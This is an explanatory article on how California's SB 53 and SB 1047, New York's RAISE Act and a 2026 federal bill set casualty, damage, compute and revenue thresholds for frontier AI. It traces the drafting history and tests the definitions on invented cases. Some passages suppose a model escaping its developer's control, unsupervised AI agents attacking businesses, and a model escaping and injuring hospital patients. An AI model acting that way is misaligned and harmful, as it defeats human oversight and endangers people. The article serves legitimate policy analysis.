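# Numeric harm thresholds in AI laws, bills and company safety frameworks

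## What numeric thresholds do in AI rules

Laws, bills and company policies on advanced AI use numbers to define when a duty begins. The number may be a count of people killed or injured, the dollar value of damage, the amount of computation used to train a model, or the yearly revenue of the company that trained it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses all four. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call it the first state bill on catastrophic AI risk to become law. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and members of Congress introduced a national bill in July 2026.

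The figures 50 people, $1 billion and 10^26 operations recur across these texts, but the consequences of a model or company crossing them vary widely.

### Three jobs for a number

A coverage trigger determines which models or companies a rule applies to. A severity cutoff sets the minimum harm that counts. Other numbers limit or set how soon a company must report an accident, how large a fine can be, and how long a government may keep a model off the market.

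SB 53 has all of these, and they work in sequence. The enacted text, available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), first defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious accidents.

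If the developer and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in total in the preceding calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. It must write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Only large frontier developers can face the Act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller company above the compute threshold must still report an accident, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

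SB 53 sets its severity cutoff in the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A large developer's framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks. SB 53 bars a company from releasing a model that poses such a risk only so far as the company's own framework does.

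The threshold for reporting is usually much lower than 51 casualties. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts as such an incident if it causes a single death or bodily injury. So does theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, if somebody is hurt as a result.

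Earlier bills used the severity cutoff to define which risks would bar a model's release. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have prohibited the release of a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". In AGORA's text of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), critical harm meant mass casualties, a term the bill did not define, or in some cases at least $500 million of damage. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, also barred deployment of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or of doing at least $1 billion in damage (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025).

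The ban with a threshold of 100 people would have constrained a developer more than the disclosure law with a threshold of 50, even though the lower threshold is stricter by itself.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Training a model means running data through a network of parameters and repeatedly adjusting them, using addition and multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations. SB 1047 also covered computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A real cluster with that top speed would take longer, because clusters run below their theoretical maximum. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that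 adapts or improves a model), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by moving work into later stages.

Compute is a proxy for risk, and the case for using it rests on how hard the alternatives are to apply. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) separate thresholds based on compute from those based on capability (what a model can do) and on risk (how likely a harm is, and how bad). Regulators care most about risk, but any estimate for rare or novel catastrophes rests on debatable assumptions. Raman and colleagues expect the range of plausible estimates to be very broad, while a rule needs a single cutoff. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and say compute has become the common first filter for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny.

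The European Union's AI Act also uses training compute as a filter. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely more on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in areas such as weapons development, cyberattack or autonomous action at which the company requires stronger safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. SB 53 links company thresholds to a harm threshold set by the legislature. The statute fixes the size of the harm, each large developer chooses the tests that show whether a model could cause it, and the state can fine a developer that departs from its own written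 framework.

Compute and revenue thresholds also separate large companies from small ones, which was itself a political aim. SB 53's legislative findings set out the goal of following the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Supporters of SB 1047 similarly argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a $100 million training-cost test would leave the vast majority of startups with little or nothing new to do. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lead sponsor of the 2026 federal bill, promotes it as oversight of "the largest developers and most advanced models".

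It is less certain that size indicates danger, and California's legislators seem to have known this. They also acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need a separate law. Singer and Phillips-Robins point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose latest models in October 2025 fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The example is limited evidence, because a model that is easy to jailbreak is a catastrophic danger only if it can do something catastrophic once jailbroken. Their more fundamental point is that as training methods become more efficient, developers will be able to build more capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

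### Fixed numbers and open standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, from standards, whose content a court or regulator decides case by case. For example, "more than 10^26 operations" is a rule and "unreasonable risk" is a standard.

Rules are attractive because a developer can check them before spending any money. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The revenue test is simple and can be applied early, since it uses revenue from a year that has already ended. Compute is harder for outsiders to verify: a developer knows its own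 total, but Singer and Phillips-Robins had only outside analysts' estimates when they wrote that a few models had passed 10^26. SB 1047's cost test would have been harder still to verify, because it priced a training run at average cloud rates "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Each year, cheaper computing pushes more models over a compute threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable, while better algorithms allow dangerous models to stay below it. The Department of Technology's yearly review addresses this problem for the thresholds that determine coverage. The review does not extend to the definition of catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion will stay the same until the legislature changes them.

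A standard can keep up with industry practice without amendment. Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. As the industry improved, the standard would have become stricter. The drawback is that nobody knows exactly what the standard requires until somebody litigates it. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York raised a similar objection when she signed the first RAISE text in December 2025. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement she negotiated, New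 York State Senate bill S. 8828 (2026), adopted California's definitions almost word for word and dropped the ban on deployment.

In practice, rules mix numeric thresholds with qualitative standards, often within one sentence. SB 53 sets a numeric cutoff for the size of a catastrophe but not for its probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A model that is certain to contribute to an accident killing 40 people therefore falls below the cutoff. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 has a higher expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) of 100 deaths, but its risk counts only if that chance is "material", and the statute gives no figure for deciding this.

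The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026), goes further in this direction. It keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but adds a balancing test, under which safeguards are acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that this leaves AI companies to do the cost-benefit analysis on their own products, with a strong incentive to release them. This is a reasonable objection, but it applies less to the largest developers because an outside body with a government licence would judge whether their safety practices are adequate. Developers one tier down would need only an audit showing that they follow their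 own framework, as Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains.

### The main American texts compared

The two California bills, the two versions of the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act set the following thresholds, listed in date order. The casualty thresholds include serious injuries as well as deaths, except in SB 1047.

| Instrument | People | Dollars of damage | Training compute | Revenue | Legal status | What the numbers trigger |
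|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | No test | Vetoed September 2024 | Ban on release at unreasonable risk; yearly outside audit; incident reports within 72 hours |
| RAISE Act as passed (New York, June 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | No test; developer must have spent over $100 million on training compute | Signed December 2025; replaced March 2026 | Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk; incident reports within 72 hours |
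| SB 53 (California, September 2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | More than 10^26 operations | Above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Law | Published safety framework and risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Amended RAISE Act (New York, March 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | More than 10^26 operations | Above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours |
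| FRONTIER Act (US House, July 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months: above $50 million plus at least $1 billion of AI spending; top tier above $5 billion plus at least $10 billion | Bill; referred to committees 23 July 2026 | Framework and yearly audit; licensed outside assessment for the top tier; emergency orders against a model |

The dates and status of the New York law come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Those of the federal bill come from LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracker. The first RAISE text also set a lower cost threshold for models that a developer made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. It covered these models if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

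The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would restore something like the power to stop a model, which California and New York gave up. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 on a full one. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that uses the familiar figures for another purpose, to limit what the government may do to a company. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A higher number in that bill would protect the company more.

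None of SB 53's sixteen legislative findings explains the choice of 50 people, $1 billion, $500 million or 10^26 operations. Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). An earlier analysis by the same committee gives the casualty figure as more than 100, so that number also changed during drafting. Tracing the origin of the figures therefore requires the drafting record. What they measure depends on how the definitions treat injuries, property and a "single incident". Developers can also plan around a threshold they can see before training starts, so it is worth asking whether any have.

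## How California and New York arrived at 50 people and $1 billion

In early July 2025, SB 53 applied to catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave one reason for setting the threshold this high, which was that "only the most dire situations are captured". That reason would justify 1,000 people as well as 100. The committee gave no reason for the figure of 50 that replaced 100. New York's legislature also began with 100 people and moved to 50 in March 2026, when it adopted California's definitions.

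| Date | Text | People | Damage | What depended on the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | SB 1047, Senate version | "Mass casualties", from weapons only | At least $500 million, from cyberattacks or autonomous crime only | Whether a developer could certify a model as safe; bans on training and release at unreasonable risk |
| June 2024 | SB 1047, Assembly committee amendments | "Mass casualties", from weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous crime | At least $500 million, from cyberattacks or autonomous crime only | Safety protocol and audits; ban on release at unreasonable risk |
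| June 2025 | RAISE Act as passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk |
| 8 July 2025 | SB 53 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Published safety protocol and reports |
| 16 July 2025 | SB 53, Assembly committee amendments | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Published safety protocol and reports; outside audits from 2030 |
| September 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Published safety framework and risk summaries |
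| March 2026 | Amended RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Published safety framework and risk summaries |

### SB 1047: $500 million and "mass casualties"

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, initially used different measures for different harms. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March 2024 text, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon had to cause mass casualties to count. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure had to cause at least $500 million in damage, as did a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. A last clause covered other threats of comparable severity. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and killed patients but caused less than $500 million in damage could therefore count only under that clause.

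Under that version, before training a large model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would be capable of harms above the cutoff, with a margin for safety. A developer that could do so certified this under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the bill's safeguards. A higher dollar figure therefore helped developers, because they had to rule out only the largest attacks.

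The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed its members to two thresholds, the computing power that brought a model under the bill and the amount of harm the bill aimed to prevent. To explain the compute threshold, it quoted a statement from Wiener, who argued that models larger than any yet trained might have dangerous abilities, and it noted that President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number. On harm, the committee called the necessary level of "potential carnage" "substantial" and repeated the list of categories, but it did not explain why the threshold was $500 million.

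The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the bill but called the $500 million figure "remarkably high" and said it would be extremely hard to assess in early testing. It asked Wiener to drop the dollar cutoff for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, and to count property damage from weapons too.

The point about testing is a good one. A developer can test whether a model finds and exploits a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, but not how much the resulting blackout would cost, because that depends on the weather, the length of the repairs and which customers lose power. Without the cutoff, however, a model able to assist even a minor cyberattack on infrastructure would have counted as having a hazardous capability. The committee quoted the institute's objection at length but did not answer it.

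In June 2024 the bill reached the Assembly, where amendments changed the cutoff but kept the dollar amount. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) sets out the new definition of "critical harm". Cyberattacks and autonomous crime now met the cutoff if they caused either mass casualties or $500 million in damage, which closed most of the gap in the hospital example. The weapons clause still had no dollar alternative. The committee also abolished developers' self-certification, so the cutoff now mainly determined which models a developer could not release.

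The committee defended that ban by saying it would prohibit the use of models "only in extreme cases", meaning those with unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive economic damage. Like the phrase "most dire situations" a year later, this explains why the threshold is high but not why it was set at a particular number.

The committee also did not say how many casualties count as mass casualties, but an example in its analysis suggests that it probably did not reserve the phrase for thousands of deaths. The earlier text exempted harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The committee worried that this might exclude an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could have picked up a knife instead. The new definition would cover the robot only if its victims amounted to mass casualties. This is weak evidence, since the committee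 was discussing the exemption and may not have considered the number of victims.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the long extracts of his objections that the Assembly committee later reprinted, he objected to which models the bill covered, but did not say that $500 million was too low or that "mass casualties" was too vague.

### More than 100 people in SB 53

Wiener's 2025 disclosure bill had a single severity cutoff for every kind of harm. The version of 8 July, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed for its hearing on 16 July, replaced "mass casualties" with more than 100 people killed or seriously injured and doubled the dollar figure to more than $1 billion. It also counted property damage for harms involving weapons, as the Future of Life Institute had asked in 2024, although the committee did not credit the institute with the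 change.

SB 53 also lacked SB 1047's clause on harms of comparable severity, which made the numbers matter more. A prosecutor could have argued under SB 1047 that an attack causing $400 million in damage was as grave as the listed harms, but SB 53 covers an attack of that size only if it also kills or seriously injures enough people to meet the threshold.

The committee tied its definition to the work of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts Newsom convened after the veto. In its final report of June 2025, the group advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of earlier technology such as search engines. The committee quoted this advice and then introduced its definition of catastrophic risk with the words "To that end".

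Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, can help justify which kinds of harm the definition covers. The committee argued, for example, that a search engine might direct somebody to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could guide the same person through making a new one. But marginal risk can't be used to set the number of casualties. A model might greatly increase the chance of an attack that kills 20 people without increasing the chance of one that kills thousands. A rule based on marginal risk alone would cover the smaller attack and ignore the larger one.

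The committee also described evidence that frontier models could be dangerous. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In another case, researchers altered a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. These examples show what the systems made easier, but they include no estimate of how many people an attack would kill or how much it would cost, so they give no basis for setting the thresholds at 100 people or $1 billion.

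In his statement to the committee, Wiener referred to the working group's "growing evidence" of severe harm. He gave figures for the computing power and spending of the companies that the bill would cover, but none for the harm. The bill's draft findings also gave no figures for the harm, though one justified the figure of 10^26 operations by stating that it captured the current frontier and only well-funded developers. The committee's amendments appear to have deleted that finding, since the two findings after it each moved up a letter.

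In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and allied industry groups called the definition of catastrophic risk "overly broad" but did not propose another number. They wanted it to exclude matters such as blackmail and theft by deception, and they thought it was contradictory to cover both a single incident and a longer "scheme, or course of conduct". Their main worry was that existing software could already help people cause harm on this scale. That objection concerns marginal risk, so raising the cutoff to 500 people would not have addressed it.

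Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that the definition lacked "clear and objective thresholds", although it contained two numbers. The objection concerned the probability of harm, for which the bill gave no figure. The association also called a test based on $100 million of computing costs arbitrary, but that test came from SB 1047 and was not in the July text of SB 53.

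### The fall from 100 to 50

The casualty figure appears to have dropped from 100 to 50 at the hearing on 16 July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attached its proposed amendments to its analysis, and the definition there reads "more than 100 50 people", with the old figure beside the new one. The committee's discussion still uses 100 throughout.

The committee explained why it wanted developers to disclose their capability thresholds, why it added a revenue test, why urgent incidents needed a faster report, and why audits should wait until 2030. It did not mention the casualty figure. The cut must therefore fall under one of the committee's two general descriptions of what Wiener had agreed to, which were amendments that "tighten and strengthen" the bill and "various clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments".

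The first description fits better, because lowering the cutoff makes the bill stricter rather than just tidying it. Under the new figure, events that kill or seriously injure between 51 and 100 people count as catastrophes even if they do little damage to property. The analysis does not show who asked for the change or whether anybody considered a figure other than 50.

After July, the bill changed again on the Assembly floor, enough to return it to the committee for a second hearing on 11 September. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained this as she opened the hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). She limited formal testimony to two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each.

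For that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways the bill had been narrowed since its first vote to meet opponents' concerns. These included dropping the audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list omits the lowering of the threshold from 100 people to 50. That change widened the bill and probably came before the period the list covers, so its omission is no sign that the committee wanted to hide it.

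In its September analysis, the committee reused most of its July passage on catastrophic risk, including the advice on marginal risk and the comparison with search engines. It changed 100 people to 50 and removed the sentence about "the most dire situations", which had given its only reason for the severity cutoff, without adding another reason. Perhaps the committee thought that a high threshold was a weaker description of 50 people than of 100, or perhaps an editor was shortening the text.

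The final definition is also narrower than July's in ways that partly offset the lower number. It drops the reference to a scheme or course of conduct, so the harm must come from a single incident. Suppose a model helps one group carry out ten separate attacks, each of which seriously injures 11 people. The July text could have counted all 110 victims together as the result of one scheme. Under the enacted text, a court that treated the attacks as ten incidents would count 11 victims in each, far below the cutoff. A single attack with 60 victims would meet the enacted cutoff but not July's.

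The dollar figure stayed at $1 billion, but its coverage narrowed in a similar way. By September, a fall in share prices no longer counted as property damage. This matters because a large listed company can lose $1 billion of market value in a day on ordinary bad news.

One floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", and another analysis of the same version of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), uses the same words. Both leave out serious injuries, which the bill counts equally with deaths, so members of the Assembly who relied on these summaries would have had a slightly wrong idea of the cutoff. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the bill's definition but not the summaries' version. Neither analysis gives a reason for the figure of 50 in its comments on the bill, and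 both refer readers to the policy committee's analysis for a fuller account.

In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups opposed the bill. They objected to its focus on large companies, the protection of trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties, but did not ask to restore the higher figure. Anthropic, which supported the bill, described the harms as "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages", without giving numbers.

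The difference between 50 and 100 casualties may have drawn little interest because it has little effect on what a developer does. The testing problem that the Future of Life Institute raised about dollar figures also applies to casualties. A company that tests whether its model can help make a nerve agent does not learn whether an attack would injure 60 people or 90, and it will treat the ability as potentially catastrophic either way. The casualty figure matters more after an accident, when somebody has to count the victims, or when a developer wants to argue that a limited hazard is outside the law. This explanation is an inference from how the tests work, and no company offered it in the committee's record.

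### New York adopts California's figures

New York's first version borrowed much from SB 1047, including the term "critical harm", the ban on deployment, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the $100 million test for training costs. But it changed the harm thresholds, replacing undefined mass casualties with a count of 100 people and doubling the dollar figure.

A few weeks later, SB 53 had almost the same pair of figures. The only difference was that New York's bill required 100 or more victims and California's required more than 100. Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it is unclear who borrowed from whom. New York's legislature acted first, but the date a bill passes is little evidence of when its drafters chose a number. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the bills and found that they "similarly define" the risks.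 It did not say whether one state had copied the other or both had used a common draft.

The direction of the second change, from California to New York, is much clearer. The bill Newsom signed in September 2025 already used California's figure of 50. The first RAISE text still used 100 when Governor Hochul signed it in December, and the replacement with California's definitions followed in March 2026. New York also replaced its own "at least" $1 billion with California's "more than" $1 billion.

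New York's lawmakers took the figure of 50 people as part of a package. If they had reconsidered the number of victims independently, they might have reached 50 too, but it is unlikely that they would also have changed "at least" to "more than". They did keep New York's own 72-hour deadline for incident reports, so they evidently cared more about that number than about the figure of 100 people, which they gave up.

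Hochul's complaint that the first text lacked specificity fits its ban on unreasonable risk much better than its cutoff of 100 people. The complaint does not explain the new cutoff of 50, which is no more specific.

New York more likely adopted the whole set of definitions to make its law uniform with California's. Companies that train frontier models operate in both states, and common definitions let them use one safety framework and one method of assessing risk for both. In its letter supporting SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, Anthropic wrote that it would prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations". The match between the two laws is documented, but it is an inference that New York's negotiators agreed to it to avoid a patchwork.

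### Possible origins of the numbers

The drafting history rules out some explanations for the figures, including that somebody calculated $1 billion by putting a price on casualties. Such a calculation would have been ordinary, since government agencies use a sum per death avoided when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. The July 2025 text set the thresholds at 100 people and $1 billion, or $10 million for each person dead or seriously injured. When the drafters cut the number of people to 50, they left the dollar figure at $1 billion, which doubled the implied price to $20 million. If they had been working from a price per person, they would have lowered the dollar figure to $500 million.

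Inflation does not explain the increase from $500 million to $1 billion either. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figures each year for consumer prices, starting in 2026. But at 3 percent a year, $500 million takes more than 23 years to double, and the March 2024 and July 2025 texts are only 16 months apart.

Lawmakers also do not appear to have set higher thresholds for stricter duties. A ban on release might warrant a higher threshold than a duty to publish documents, because a mistaken ban does more damage to a company. But in the summer of 2025, practically the same figures, 100 people and $1 billion, applied to a ban in New York and a disclosure duty in California. SB 1047 likewise kept its $500 million figure when the test it belonged to changed from one for self-certification to one for release. New York did lower its casualty figure when it dropped its ban, but it was copying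 California, whose law had no ban.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited precedents for other numbers in SB 53. It compared the compute threshold with those in SB 1047 and the EU AI Act, and it noted that Anthropic had recently referred to a $100 million revenue threshold in describing its own transparency proposal. The committee also quoted safety documents from Google and OpenAI, but the thresholds in those passages concern what a model can do, such as giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and include no death toll or dollar amount of damage. When it explained the severity cutoff, the committee cited no past disaster, insurance practice or company policy.

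The best remaining explanation is that drafters wanted a large, round number that would keep ordinary accidents out of the law, and that they started from the previous bill. Two of the three advocacy groups that sponsored SB 1047, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, so people who knew the earlier cutoff well were involved in the later one. Starting from the previous bill would explain why the dollar figure exactly doubled and the casualty figure exactly halved. This is still a guess about private negotiations, and a memo or email from them could disprove it.

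## How the legal definitions count deaths and dollars

Whether a harm reaches a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion depends on which injuries, losses and events are added together. The enacted text of SB 53, as archived by AGORA, settles part of this and leaves the rest to the courts. The harm must be large enough, arise from a single incident, and happen in one of a few listed ways. All three conditions are required, which is easy to miss in summaries. For example, Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattacks and loss of control as separate items beside the casualty figure. On that reading, any cyberattack a model carried out unsupervised would qualify, even if it cost the victim only $5,000.

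### Risk and cause

The definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm. The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". Because the definition covers potential harm, an accident that injures 20 people may reveal a catastrophic risk if a similar accident could easily injure 200.

The four activities cover more than public release. A company that only stores a model creates a catastrophic risk if thieves could foreseeably take it and use it in a large attack. A model can also contribute materially to deaths without being their main cause. It probably does so if a terrorist group already has the money, laboratory and pathogen for an attack, and the model solves the one problem the group could not.

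### People

"More than 50" means at least 51. Deaths and serious injuries most naturally count together, so 11 deaths and 40 serious injuries would meet the threshold. The Assembly floor analyses and the September 2025 synopsis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mention only deaths.

The Act does not define "serious injury" either. Elsewhere it uses "bodily injury" for a reportable loss of control and "serious physical injury" for the 24-hour deadline. A lawyer could argue that the drafters deliberately left "bodily" and "physical" out of the catastrophe definition so that it would include severe psychiatric harm. A court might equally decide that the drafters meant much the same thing by all three terms.

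Casualties and property damage are counted separately, not combined, so an attack that seriously injures 50 people and destroys exactly $1 billion of property meets neither threshold.

### Property

In July 2025 the bill counted "damage to rights in money or property", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that month's hearing (2025). The final Act counts "damage to, or loss of, property" and defines property as tangible or intangible. Stolen money should still count, since a bank balance is intangible property.

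Costs that leave no asset damaged or missing are harder to classify, such as the sales a shop loses while its website is down or the fees it pays consultants to clean its network. A lawyer could have tried to fit these under "rights in money" but will find it harder to fit them under "property". Copied data is also hard to classify. If a model copies a company's customer records, the company still has them, so the copying counts as a loss only if a court treats lost secrecy as damage.

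The exclusion of lost share value is clearer. If an attack destroys $300 million of equipment at a listed power company and its market value falls by $2 billion in response, only the $300 million counts. This is sensible up to a point, because the fall in share price partly reflects the equipment loss, so counting both would count some of the damage twice.

### Listed routes and exclusions

The harm must also result from help with weapons, a cyberattack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control.

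The oversight condition excludes many attacks in which people use AI as a tool. July's text covered a model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so it also covered models that help human hackers. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Kyla Guru of Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's model to spy on 30 organisations. Guru said the AI did about 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to the transcript in CalMatters. If a similar campaign caused $5 billion in damage, a developer could still argue that its operators supervised the model, which would keep the campaign outside this part of the definition.

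The list of crimes also shrank, from any serious or violent felony to murder, assault, extortion and theft. Arson, a serious felony in California, is not on the final list. A $1.2 billion fire that a model deliberately started with warehouse robots would therefore count only if the model had also evaded control, or committed a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes. The model probably would have evaded control, unless its user had told it to start the fire.

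The Act excludes some risks altogether. A developer is not responsible for information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form in a textbook or another source that is not a foundation model. The Act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include a lawful military operation. The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software without contributing materially. It adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

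### Three invented cases

Suppose AI agents with no human supervising them break into 2,000 businesses over three months. They use the same method each time and do $1 million of property damage to each business, or $2 billion in total.

SB 1047 would have covered this, because its cutoff was $500 million and it did not require the damage to come from a single incident. Its clause on critical infrastructure referred to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", and its clause on autonomous crime could have covered attacks on ordinary businesses. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would also have covered it, because it allowed the harm to arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

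Under the enacted SB 53, the outcome depends on what a court counts as one incident. If each intrusion is a separate incident, the largest loss is $1 million, a thousandth of the cutoff. A prosecutor could argue that the whole campaign is one incident and cite the Act's instruction to construe it liberally. But legislators deleted the words that covered schemes, and courts often treat such deletions as deliberate. The prosecutor would have a better case if the agents had hit all 2,000 businesses in the same hour through one flaw in shared software.

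Even then, the kind of loss would matter. If $600,000 of each victim's $1 million loss came from lost sales, and the court decided that lost sales are not property, the remaining $400,000 each would total $800 million, which is below the cutoff.

In another case, a model escapes its operator's control and disrupts hospital equipment, seriously injuring 49 people. That is two people short of the enacted cutoff, but the developer must still report the incident because any bodily injury from a loss of control is enough. If a human attacker had directed the model to disrupt the equipment, there might have been no loss of control and therefore no duty to report.

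Slow harm is even harder to fit into the legal definitions. Suppose a chatbot gives bad medical advice that seriously injures ten people a month for a year, or 120 in all. A court would probably treat the conversations as separate incidents, and bad medical advice is also not one of the listed routes to harm. Lowering the threshold from 50 people to five would not make these injuries count.

| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
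|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 linked intrusions costing $1 million each | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered, unless a court treats the campaign as one incident |
| 49 people seriously injured after a model escapes control | Unclear, because the bill did not define "mass casualties" | Below the cutoff of more than 100, but reportable | Below the cutoff of more than 50, but reportable |
| Bad medical advice that seriously injures 120 people over a year | Possible only under the clause on harms of comparable severity | Not covered, because no listed capability is involved | Not covered, because no listed route is involved and the injuries are probably separate incidents |

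### Duties that depend on the cutoff

Most of a large developer's duties, including its safety framework and its reports on internal use, concern catastrophic risk, so the 50-person and $1 billion figures apply even when nobody has been hurt. The Act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from making false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks.

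A company can break these rules without any accident. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have done so with its latest releases by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control, as reported by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

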